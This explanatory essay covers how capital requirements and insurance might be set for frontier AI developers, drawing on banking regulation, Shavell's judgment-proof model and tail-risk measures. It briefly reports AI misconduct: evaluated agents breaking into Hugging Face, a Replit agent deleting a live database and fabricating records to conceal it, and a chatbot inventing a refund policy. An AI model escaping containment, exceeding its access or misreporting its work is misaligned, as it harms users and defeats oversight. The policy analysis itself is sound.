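# Setting capital requirements for rare and severe AI incidents

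## What a capital requirement is and why it has been proposed for AI

A capital requirement is a rule that makes a firm finance part of its business with its owners' money, so that the owners bear a large loss before anyone else does. Banks and insurers have worked under such rules for decades. Since 2024, a handful of writers on AI policy have proposed a similar requirement, or compulsory insurance instead, for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry that an AI system could cause more damage than its developer could pay for.

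Capital is the difference between what a firm owns and what it owes, so "holding" capital does not mean setting cash aside. A firm with assets of $10 billion and debts of $9 billion has $1 billion of capital, and it can lose that much before its creditors lose anything. Risk capital is the amount of capital a firm must have to absorb losses beyond those it expects in an ordinary year.

### Expected and unexpected loss

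A hypothetical company sells access to an AI model. About forty of its deployments go wrong each year, costing an average of $400,000 each in refunds, repairs and small settlements, or $16 million in total. Each year there is also a 1 in 500 chance that the model brings down customers' systems on a large scale, which would cost $2 billion. That risk adds an average of $4 million a year, so the company's expected loss is $20 million a year.

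In nearly every year the company loses about $16 million, so it looks prudent if it has built the expected loss of $20 million into its prices. In a disaster year it loses $2 billion, a hundred times the expected figure. Everything above the $20 million is unexpected loss, which risk capital exists to cover. If the company has $500 million of capital, it fails, and the people harmed are left with about $1.5 billion of damage.

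Provisions, unlike capital, are sums that a firm deducts in its accounts for losses it already foresees, so they cover the $20 million. The distinction can be unclear in practice. In 1991 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international banking standards, had to amend its rules to define which general provisions a bank could count as capital.

Insurance moves the loss onto another firm's capital in return for a premium. An insurer that charged the company exactly $4 million a year for the $2 billion risk would break even on average over the centuries, but it would go bankrupt in the year the loss occurred unless it had capital of its own. The insurer's investors want a return on that capital, so the premium has to be higher than $4 million.

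Legal liability determines who owes money but doesn't ensure that they can pay it. A court can order the company to pay $2 billion but collect only $500 million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The law professor Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that any part of a judgment above an AI company's liquidation value adds no deterrence. The owners of the invented company would lose the same amount in an accident that costs $600 million as in one that costs $60 billion, so they have no financial reason to spend more on preventing the second.

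### Frequency, severity and the heavy tail

Actuaries split a year's losses into frequency, the number of incidents, and severity, the size of each. Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann, in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, carry this method over from insurance to banks. If N is the number of incidents and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes, the year's total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

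When the sizes of the losses all follow one distribution and do not depend on the number of losses, N, the average total loss, S, is the average number times the average size. For the company's small mishaps, that is 40 × $400,000 = $16 million. The usual model for N is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 40 typically differs from that by about six. A year with 60 mishaps would be very unusual, and even the resulting $24 million loss would not ruin the firm, whereas a single severe incident would.

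How severe losses can get depends on the shape of their distribution. Human heights have a light tail. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, about one and a half times the average, and adding him to a group of a thousand men raises their mean height by roughly a millimetre. Disaster losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses stay likely enough for a few events to dominate the total. The company's $2 billion event costs more than 125 years of its ordinary mishaps. For a real case, Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

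The bell curve is a poor guide to how much capital to hold. Embrechts and his co-authors warn that insurance and operational losses are often too heavy-tailed for it to approximate a year's total loss, even though that total is a sum of many independent parts. Skewed curves with the right mean, variance and skewness do better but may still understate the chance of very large losses.

A regulator has to say how rare a loss the firm must survive. For operational losses, the Basel II rules discussed below asked banks to cover 99.9% of outcomes over one year, which leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger loss. That threshold is called value at risk, and the average loss beyond it is called expected shortfall. The invented company would need about $2 billion, since its one-in-500 disaster is more likely than the one-in-a-thousand cutoff. A supervisor of a hundred firms that all just meet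 the standard should still expect one of them to lose more than its required capital every ten years or so. There is little data for estimating such rare losses. The Committee asked banks for five years of their own loss data, and Embrechts and colleagues doubted that anyone had enough repeated observations to predict losses of this size.

### From the 8% ratio to the three pillars

The central bank governors of ten large economies set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany shook currency markets. The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s led the committee to focus on capital, which was falling at the main international banks while risks grew. The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Risk-weighting means a safe asset counts for less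 than its full value. A $100 million loan requires $8 million of capital at full weight and $4 million at half weight.

*The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) finds no rationale for the 8% except that it broadly matched what banks outside Japan already did. Nobody derived it from a model of losses. That offers some reassurance to an authority that has to pick a first number for AI without data, but bank regulators could average over a long practice of reserving, and frontier developers have no comparable practice.

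Banks that considered their own risk management strong complained that the charge was arbitrary, and the Committee partly conceded. Its January 1996 amendment let banks use internal models for the first time, to set capital against movements in market prices, but it multiplied the figures those models produced. Banks objected that their models were precise enough without a multiplier. The Committee replied, in an overview published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), that the multiplier was needed to turn a daily estimate into a cushion against losses that accumulate over a long period of bad markets.

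Market risk models were relatively easy to test. If a model estimates a daily loss that the bank should stay within on 99 days out of 100, losses should exceed it on two or three days in 250 trading days, and a supervisor can count those days. Power gives this kind of testing as one reason why models could almost replace the regulator's discretion for market risk. The same test doesn't work for a loss expected to be exceeded only once in a thousand years, because there are too few breaches to count.

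The rules next came to cover operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people, systems or outside events. The textbook chapter *OpRisk in Perspective* gives the usual account, that the term came into use after 1995, when a trader at Barings hid bets on Asian markets and destroyed the bank. Another textbook chapter, *Operational Risk*, puts the loss at $1 billion. Power corrects this account. "Operations risk" had been an official term since 1991, and the Committee was already reconsidering its 1988 rules when regulators "marshalled" Barings to give the new category a history. He checked the annual reports of ten major banks and found only two that mentioned operational risk before 1998, though he calls the sample non-systematic. On his account, regulators built the category first and then used the accident to illustrate it, so an authority for AI need not wait for a comparable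 accident.

When supervisors announced in 1999 that they would require banks to hold capital against operational risk, the head of one large international bank called it "the dopiest thing I have ever seen". The supervisors responded with a list of more than a hundred bank losses above $100 million each. Convention and bargaining again determined the size of the requirement. The Committee began with a benchmark of 20% of existing minimum capital, based on observed practice, and later cut it to 12%. Power quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's suspicion that the new emphasis on operational risk was partly a smokescreen for an add-on that would keep total capital from falling.

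Basel II, which the Committee released in June 2004, arranged all this in three pillars:

- minimum capital requirements, which say how much a bank must have;
- supervisory review, in which the supervisor examines the bank's own assessment of its risks and its controls;
- disclosure, which lets investors and counterparties judge the bank for themselves.

During the financial crisis of 2007–09, many observers lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported. The Basel Committee later restricted banks' use of their own models to calculate capital requirements, and ended it for operational risk.

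Operational risk is the part of this history closest to AI. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failures Weil picks out, weakened safeguards and breached containment, are failures of process and system. But AI has no comparable list of large losses. The law firm Baker Botts observed in a November 2026 note that the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had so far caused neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths.

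### How the idea reached AI

The first proposals relied on insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as its model. It argues that developers alone should be liable for catastrophic AI events, regardless of fault and up to a cap, and should be required to insure that liability. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. More recently, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put the frontier companies' own money at stake.

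Weil explains why the market will not produce this discipline unaided. People who buy an electrical appliance are usually the people it might burn, so they want it tested. When an AI model attacks a company's computers, the victim may be neither its developer nor its user, in which case no customer was asking for the victim to be protected. Developers also have little reason to buy insurance against losses that would bankrupt them anyway.

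These schemes require a developer to buy a claim on a wider pool of capital. In a 2026 post on an online forum, a former investment-bank trader proposed a capital requirement in the strict sense, with each laboratory holding its own reserve. The size of the reserve would depend on how capable the laboratory's models were and how far outsiders could verify them. The illustrative rates ranged from 1–3% of revenue for narrow, formally verified systems to 20–35% or more for highly capable systems whose reasoning nobody can check. Because the reserve would reduce earnings, investors would gain a reason to care about alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend.

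A reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas AI laboratories lend to nobody, and that people who worry about misaligned AI worry more about extinction than about money. The author agreed that the non-financial harms matter more but defended the reserve as a measure that policymakers can actually adopt. The objection about lending is weak because drivers and nuclear operators lend to nobody either, yet, as Weil notes, they must show that they can pay for the harm they may do. The objection about extinction is much stronger, because no reserve can compensate the dead, and Weil himself accepts that the worst AI losses would exceed any private pool of capital.

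The forum proposal also has a more mundane weakness, because it bases required capital on revenue, which can be low even when potential losses are high. At the 35% rate, a laboratory with $1 billion of revenue would hold $350 million, less than a fifth of the hypothetical company's $2 billion loss. A laboratory that had not yet begun to sell its most dangerous model would hold no capital against that model. The simplest Basel II formula for operational risk had the same defect because it set capital at a fixed percentage of gross income.

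### The law at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers in general to hold risk capital or to insure against severe AI incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In Basel's terms, the states have begun with disclosure and not minimum capital. California's statute also does little to assign liability, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), and it caps financial penalties at $1 million.

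The bills before Congress mostly take the same approach. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), the Frontier Act of July 2026 would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Senators have also discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that it is unlikely to become law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft from the developer Anthropic that would let a court halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage from certain causes. None of the duties listed in that article would ensure that the developer could pay for damage on that scale.

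The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who pays. Without capital or insurance, a defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it owes. Vietnam's AI law requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate the injured party, and Conventus Law expects the parties there to want insurance in practice.

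Russia comes closest to an exception. Since 5 January 2025, liability insurance has been compulsory in its "experimental legal regimes", zones where firms may test digital technology, such as telemedicine and highly automated vehicles, under relaxed rules. When AI causes harm in such a regime, the regulator must convene a commission to establish the circumstances, and the firm can lose its place in the regime as a result of the findings, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). Баттахов and Овчинникова (2024) object in *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* that the statute leaves each regime's programme to set the insured events and sums. They also find it unclear whether the developer or the firm running the trial is liable, and they want the law to cover damage to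 the environment as well as to life, health and property.

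## Deciding which harms and which firms the requirement covers

An authority cannot set the size of a capital requirement until it knows what the money is for, because different purposes call for different amounts and forms of capital. Capital can pay people harmed by an AI incident. It can give a developer's owners so much to lose that they spend more on preventing one. It can also fund a failing developer for the months it needs to shut its systems down safely.

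### What the money is for

If the aim is compensation, the authority starts from the claims that victims could bring. An insurance policy or a public fund works as well as the developer's own capital, provided it would still pay if the developer went bankrupt. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, suspects that compensation is the main reason governments make drivers, builders and carriers of hazardous waste show that they can pay. He thinks this justification is weak because lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to victims. In one American survey he cites, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

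If the aim is prevention, the owners' own money has to be at risk, but the amount can be well below the worst possible harm, and the requirement can cover fewer kinds of harm. Shavell finds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers already press for products that are safe for them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that strike outsiders. The argument assumes that customers know the risk they are taking. They would soon learn of forty small mishaps a year, but few could judge a 1 in 500 chance of a $2 billion failure.

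If the aim is a safe closure, the requirement depends on running costs. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a month on guarding its models against theft, monitoring them and serving customers who cannot switch at once, and an orderly closure takes 18 months. It needs $1.8 billion for the closure, whether its worst accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. In this case the firm does have to keep cash, or assets it can sell quickly. Victims would have a claim on the same cash, so the authority must decide whether paying them or funding the closure comes first, and it cannot count the same money towards both.

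### The judgment-proof problem

A judgment-proof firm has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care it takes. In a simplified form of his model, with x as yearly spending on safety, p(x) as the yearly chance of a disaster at that spending, h as the harm and y as the most the firm can pay:

cost to society = x + p(x) × h

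cost to the firm = x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Suppose a developer has $10 billion of assets and no debts, and its systems could do $100 billion of harm. The yearly chance of disaster is $1 million divided by its safety spending, so spending $100 million leaves a 1% chance. The best amount for society is about $316 million. The chance is then 0.32%, the expected harm is also about $316 million, and another dollar spent on safety would reduce expected harm by less than a dollar.

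The owners count only the $10 billion they could lose. Once they have spent $100 million on safety, the chance of disaster is 1%, so they expect to lose $100 million, and another dollar on safety would save them less than a dollar. They stop there, which would be right if the harm were $10 billion, but leaves the chance of disaster three times what it should be.

The owners are also too willing to be in the business at all. Safety and expected losses cost them $200 million a year but cost society $1.1 billion. If the business earns $500 million a year before those costs, the owners go ahead and society is $600 million a year worse off.

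In Shavell's 2005 model each person's assets are fixed, so a minimum only decides who may take part. Those it lets in are no more careful than before. Firms can raise money, however, and Shavell cites work by the economist Pitchford in which a minimum makes owners put in more capital and the firm then takes more care. In the example it would look like this:

| Capital the developer can lose | Safety spending it chooses | Yearly chance of disaster | Yearly cost to society |
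|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | 1% | $1.1 billion |
| $40 billion | $200 million | 0.5% | $700 million |
| $100 billion | $316 million | 0.32% | $632 million |

The first $30 billion of extra capital saves society $400 million a year, but the next $60 billion saves only $68 million a year. If that $60 billion costs society even 0.12% a year more than other financing, prevention alone does not justify requiring it. Shavell reaches the same conclusion more generally, finding that the best minimum requirement tends to be less than the harm as long as capital costs something to raise.

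These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell found the problem milder under this rule, because a firm that takes due care avoids liability. If courts in the example set due care at $316 million of safety spending, the developer would comply once it had more than $25 billion to lose. At exactly $25 billion, a developer that took less than due care would spend $158 million on safety and expect to pay $158 million in damages, which together equal the cost of due care. An authority might therefore require capital equal to a quarter of the harm under negligence and much more under strict liability, but that approach requires courts to know what due care is for a frontier model.

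Under a capital rule, owners still ignore any harm beyond the required amount. The rule also does not correct their beliefs about risk, and Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in this young industry. Owners who think the disaster is a tenth as likely as it really is would spend only $100 million on safety, even with the full $100 billion at stake.

Insurance can encourage care better than a capital requirement if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. In Shavell's example, an uninsured person with $100,000 in assets gains $100 by making an accident 0.1 percentage points less likely. With $500,000 of cover from an insurer that can observe the effort, the same effort lowers the premium by $500. If the insurer can't see the effort, cover makes people less careful, and a plain asset requirement may work better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues,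 2026), a report on AI insurance, describes a large information gap between frontier developers and the rest of the market. Until that gap narrows, it is a good reason to keep some of the developer's own capital at risk.

### Harms that money can and cannot repair

Money can repair much of the harm that AI systems have done so far. Trout and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot made up a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and made up about 4,000 records to cover it up. Such losses can be priced, and payment leaves the victim roughly as well off as before.

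Money can support a bereaved family or rebuild a power grid, but it makes up for only part of the loss from mass death or lasting damage to infrastructure, and the dollar figure depends heavily on what the authority counts. According to the estimates that Trout and colleagues use, the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $42 billion in property and $14 billion in lives, in 2026 dollars, but about $150 billion in total once lost output is included. With about 3,000 dead, that values a life at nearly $5 million, and a million deaths at nearly $5 trillion. Whoever sets a capital requirement has to put a price on lives, because the requirement must be stated in dollars. SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did not have to do this, because it defined a critical harm as certain outcomes causing either mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage (Ball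 and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. Human extinction is one such scenario, because nobody would be left to claim. If Weil is right, a capital requirement that counts only payable claims leaves out most of the expected harm.

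Insurers class a loss as a catastrophe once it reaches some hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues add a class of "societal-scale" risks, such as a mass-casualty biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure, which private markets can hardly insure at all. Their rule of thumb puts these above $50 billion. That threshold is loose, since their report also describes direct losses in the hundreds of billions. The lead author also works for a company in the AI insurance business. An authority can still use the threshold to decide when it can reasonably demand that private money cover the whole loss. Above roughly $50 billion, private money can pay only the first part, and the rest would fall to victims or the state.

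A developer's stock market value makes little difference to what the requirement should cover. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, repeats press reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. But the same article says the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If its own model caused a catastrophe, the company would still owe suppliers more than $400 billion, and its shares could lose much of their value.

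### Which losses the law sends to the developer

A harm becomes a loss for the developer only if someone can make the developer pay for it. If the law leaves the loss with the victims, even a perfect forecast of the developer's own losses will understate the harm, and capital based on that forecast will be too low to cover it.

Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the harm by doing so. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why that may be hard. An autonomous agent can do damage in ways that are difficult to foresee, and a developer can point to accepted professional practice. The developer can also argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model, by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, has broken the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated attacks, so that a developer could not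 benefit from weak safeguards.

The causal chain can be even longer. Reddy, in an essay comparing AI with nuclear power, imagines a model whose output contributes to a biological incident through several intermediate steps. A reactor accident is much easier to trace to its operator. He suggests that the law may have to presume causation in some cases and require enough transparency for investigators to reconstruct what happened.

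Strict liability removes the need to prove that the developer was at fault, but not the need to prove that its AI caused the harm. In an article for Noema magazine, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for injuries even if they took every reasonable precaution. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls strict liability viable but favors private insurance for accidents where nobody was at fault, as with car crashes and medical bills. Insurance would compensate victims, but if they buy it themselves, it does nothing to make the developer more careful.

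Even strict liability fails once the damages exceed what the firm can pay. Weil proposes that courts charge for this risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could have become one. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $50 million of damage, and the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected harm that nobody could have paid for is $1 billion, so the developer would owe $1.05 billion. A firm with $10 billion could pay that, so the threat of damages would deter it. Trout's 2024 proposal would also cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe.

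An authority working under such a law would have to add damages for near misses to the losses that capital must absorb, and it would need to know who may pay them. Shavell notes that firms cannot insure against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. If lawmakers treated these damages in the same way, only the developer's own capital could cover them. Someone would also have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is as hard for a court as for a regulator.

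Weil acknowledges that the idea deters only disasters that are related to smaller, more likely accidents. A model that behaved well until one irreversible failure would produce no near misses to punish. Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the danger of a disaster. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* addresses this by tying the damages for an accident to how much the measures that prevent it also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

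### Developer, builder or user

Several firms can be involved when an AI model harms someone. Trout and colleagues distinguish the model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, from the downstream developer, which builds an agent on the model, and the deployer, which uses the agent in its own organisation. In the Air Canada case, the airline paid as the deployer.

One argument for putting the capital requirement on the model developer is that the developer can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, as Trout reports from earlier studies of AI liability. Another is that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Only the developer's capital could reflect the total loss, because each business would see only its own small share.

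Deployers control some things that developers do not. A hospital, for example, decides whether an agent may alter patient records or only read them, and it would have less reason to be careful if it were never liable. One answer is exclusive liability, in which victims may sue only the developer, but the developer can usually recover the money from others. This also avoids duplicate capital. If three firms each held $2 billion against the same $2 billion accident, $4 billion of the total would be unnecessary.

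Shavell's analysis suggests that holding one party liable for another's accidents works only if the party that pays can observe and influence the other's care. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can often see which tools an agent uses and whether the customer has switched off the content filter, but it can see none of that once it has published the model's weights for others to run. Liability and insurance for builders and deployers therefore seem enough for ordinary losses. The capital requirement should apply to the developer and cover the losses that one model can cause everywhere at once.

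The authority must also decide which developers the requirement covers. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, after an amendment, at a cost above $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold. They would rather cover whole companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research, and they estimate that this would include five to ten firms in the United States.

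Capital requirements suit an approach that regulates companies rather than models, because only companies have balance sheets. This approach also covers accidents that happen before a model is on sale, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation. The rule would have to cover the whole corporate group, since firms can sometimes shield assets from liability. The rule would miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, so the authority would need the power to add firms by name.

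### Objections to applying capital rules to AI firms

Shavell lists the features of banking that usually justify capital rules: governments insure deposits without charging for the risk, depositors can't tell which banks are unsafe, and one bank's failure can bring down others. AI developers take no deposits, so critics have a point that the analogy is loose. But the third feature has a counterpart in AI, because many businesses depend on the same few models. A state that would rescue an essential developer is also insuring it for free, much as it insures banks. The objection does rule out copying the banks' numbers. Bank capital mainly covers losses on loans, so it can be set as a percentage of their book value, but the damage to strangers that a developer's capital would cover has no book value.

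A more serious complaint is that capital requirements put a price on something the state should forbid. The article in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that when nobody can, only licensing, testing before deployment and the power to halt are adequate. That seems right for extinction, and it would be a mistake to put a dollar figure on it and let a firm buy permission to risk it. But this is no reason to drop capital requirements for lesser harms, and the same article recommends that a licence require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms".

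Licensing also has gaps. Shavell points out that the quality of a safety rule is limited by the regulator's ability to write it, and that a firm that obeys the rule still doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so it may engage in too much risky activity. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, goes further and rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. His argument is strongest for harms that a developer could pay for or that near misses warn of. For other harms, the power to halt the activity has to come before liability.

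Capital rules also favour incumbents. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule that owners must have $2 million keeps out people with less money who would gladly have paid the $100,000. Trout answers that scholars expect the AI industry to produce natural monopolies anyway, which largely concedes the point. A better reply is that training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so these firms know how to raise money. If investors will fund the computers but not the capital, they may not expect the business to cover its risks. They may also be unable to judge those risks, in which case the rule would shut out a safe newcomer. Letting firms meet part of the requirement with insurance would reduce this problem.

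## Choosing the risk measure, the confidence level and the period

Once an authority knows which losses it wants covered, it must reduce the range of possible losses to one dollar figure. To do this, it needs a risk measure, which is the rule for picking that figure; a confidence level, which sets how severe a loss the firm must be able to survive; and a period over which to count the losses.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

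If L is the loss over the period and q is the confidence level, Embrechts and colleagues define value at risk as

VaR_q = the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − q

At 99.9%, this is the smallest amount that the firm has no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average of value at risk over every confidence level from q upwards, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write as

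ES_q = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ VaR_u du, for u from q to 1

When losses vary smoothly, that equals the average loss in the years that go beyond value at risk.

The company described earlier loses about $16 million in a normal year and has a 1 in 500 chance of losing $2 billion. Its value at risk at 99.5% is about $25 million, because the disaster's 0.2% probability is below the 0.5% cut-off. That figure would be the same if the disaster cost $200 billion. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average of the worst 0.5% of outcomes. The disaster makes up two-fifths of those, so expected shortfall is about $0.8 billion, and would rise to about $80 billion if the disaster cost $200 billion. Under value at risk, a developer therefore can't reduce its capital requirement by making a disaster smaller once it is rarer than the cut-off.

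### The standards in use

Basel II applied its one-year 99.9% standard to both loans and operational risk, but the reasons BIS gives for it concern loans. BIS admits that the level might seem high, but explains that part of the capital was "Tier 2", which absorbs losses less well than "Tier 1", and that the Basel Committee also wanted protection against errors in the banks' own estimates.

Raising the confidence level is an awkward way to allow for such errors, because the higher the level, the less data there is for estimating the loss. Giulio Mignola, then chairman of ORX, a consortium that collects banks' operational loss data, pointed out that one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the records. He concluded that Basel's 99.9% standard was misleading, as Central Banking reported in *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*. An authority for AI could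 instead choose a lower level and multiply the result by a stated factor, as the Basel Committee did for market risk in 1996. People could then see the margin for error and debate it.

Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, requires enough capital to cover the 99.5% value at risk over one year, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. The directive's preamble states the aim that ruin should occur in no more than one case in 200. *The pathways to probability* describes finance ministry officials in Brussels debating whether to use value at risk, the measure eventually adopted, or "tail VaR", another name for expected shortfall.

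The Swiss Solvency Test instead uses expected shortfall at 99% over one year, which takes into account the size of losses in the worst years as well as their frequency. The Basel Committee later replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% for banks' trading, because value at risk failed to capture losses far out in the tail. It chose 97.5% because expected shortfall at that level is almost the same as value at risk at 99% when losses follow a bell curve. The trading standard uses a base period of ten days and lengthens it for positions that take longer to sell.

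### Estimating a bad year from one large loss

A heavy tail makes value at risk fairly easy to approximate. Suppose a developer has λ losses above an amount a in an average year, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the standard model of a heavy tail. The chance that a given loss exceeds x is then

P(X > x) = (a/x)^α

where α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. For a very large x, the chance that some loss during the year exceeds it is about λ times as high. When the tail is heavy, a year's total rarely reaches an extreme level through many medium-sized losses. It gets there because one loss is enormous. The total S therefore has nearly the same tail as the largest loss:

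P(S > x) ≈ λ(a/x)^α

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − q and solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

VaR_q ≈ a(λ/(1 − q))^(1/α)

*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) credits Böcker and Klüppelberg with showing that this kind of approximation is valid for operational losses. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Basel Committee used the approximation in 2014 to estimate figures at the 99.9% confidence level from many banks' data.

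Suppose an illustrative developer has ten losses a year above $10 million and a tail index of 1.5. These round numbers are chosen for the arithmetic, not estimated from AI incidents. At 99% confidence, λ/(1 − q) is 10/0.01, or 1,000. Raising that to the power of 1/1.5 gives 100, and multiplying by $10 million gives a value at risk of about $1.0 billion. It rises to $1.6 billion at 99.5% and $4.6 billion at 99.9%.

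Averaging the formula over all levels above q gives the expected shortfall:

ES_q ≈ VaR_q × α/(α − 1)

When α is 1.5, expected shortfall is three times value at risk at every confidence level. The developer's losses exceed $4.6 billion in one year in a thousand, and in those years they average about $14 billion.

The table applies each regulatory standard to the developer over one year, although the trading standard was designed for shorter periods. The middle column gives the figure for a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average loss.

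| Standard | Where regulators use it | Bell curve | Illustrative developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99.9% | Bank operational risk, Basel II | 3.1 | $4.6 billion |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | Insurers, Solvency II | 2.6 | $1.6 billion |
| Expected shortfall, 97.5% | Bank trading | 2.3 | $1.6 billion |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | Insurers, Swiss Solvency Test | 2.7 | $3.0 billion |

The Swiss standard is only slightly stricter than the European one when losses follow a bell curve, but it requires the developer to hold nearly twice as much capital. An authority that borrowed a confidence level from finance because it assumed the standards were roughly equivalent would underestimate how much its choice affects the capital required.

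The approximation leaves out the rest of the year's losses. The developer's losses average $30 million each and total about $300 million in an ordinary year, so a more exact figure would be higher by roughly $300 million. However, Basel II let banks subtract expected losses for which they had already made provisions, and here that subtraction would nearly cancel the increase.

The shortcut's accuracy depends on the tail. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) compares the shortcut with exact results for a firm that averages a hundred losses a year. It works at high confidence levels when loss sizes vary enormously, where a bell curve does badly, but it is very inaccurate when they vary less. An authority should therefore not use it for losses like the forty small mishaps of the company described earlier.

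### When the average loss is infinite

When the tail index α is 1.1, expected shortfall is eleven times value at risk. When α is 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite at every confidence level because the average loss is infinite. Value at risk stays finite, though it can be huge. If α were 1, the developer's value at risk at 99.9% would be $100 billion.

Distributions with an infinite average fit some real losses reasonably well. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of the tail index α, including a study of bank operational losses that found values between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight business lines. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so. The estimates for losses from cyber risk and nuclear accidents are between 0.6 and 0.7. The Swiss Solvency Test assumes lighter tails, with default values between 1 and 2 for most major damage insurance. None of these estimates covers AI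 losses, but cyber incidents are similar enough that an authority can't assume α is safely above 1.

Past losses alone can't show whether the true average loss is finite, because the average of any set of records is finite. If the true average is infinite, the recorded average tends to keep growing as more incidents occur. An expected shortfall computed from ten years of data would then look precise but be too low.

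Infinite-mean losses also contradict the usual view that spreading risks makes a firm safer. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin) raised this problem for banks that modelled the frequency and severity of their losses. Under the single-loss approximation, merging two identical, independent firms doubles λ and so raises value at risk by a factor of 2^(1/α). At α = 1.5 that factor is 1.59, so the merged firm needs about 20% less capital than the two firms did separately. At α = 1 the factor is 2, so merging saves no capital.

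Suppose instead that α is 0.7 and each firm has exactly one loss a year, of at least $10 million. At a 99% confidence level, each firm needs about $7.2 billion in capital, or $14.4 billion for both. The merged firm needs more than $19 billion.

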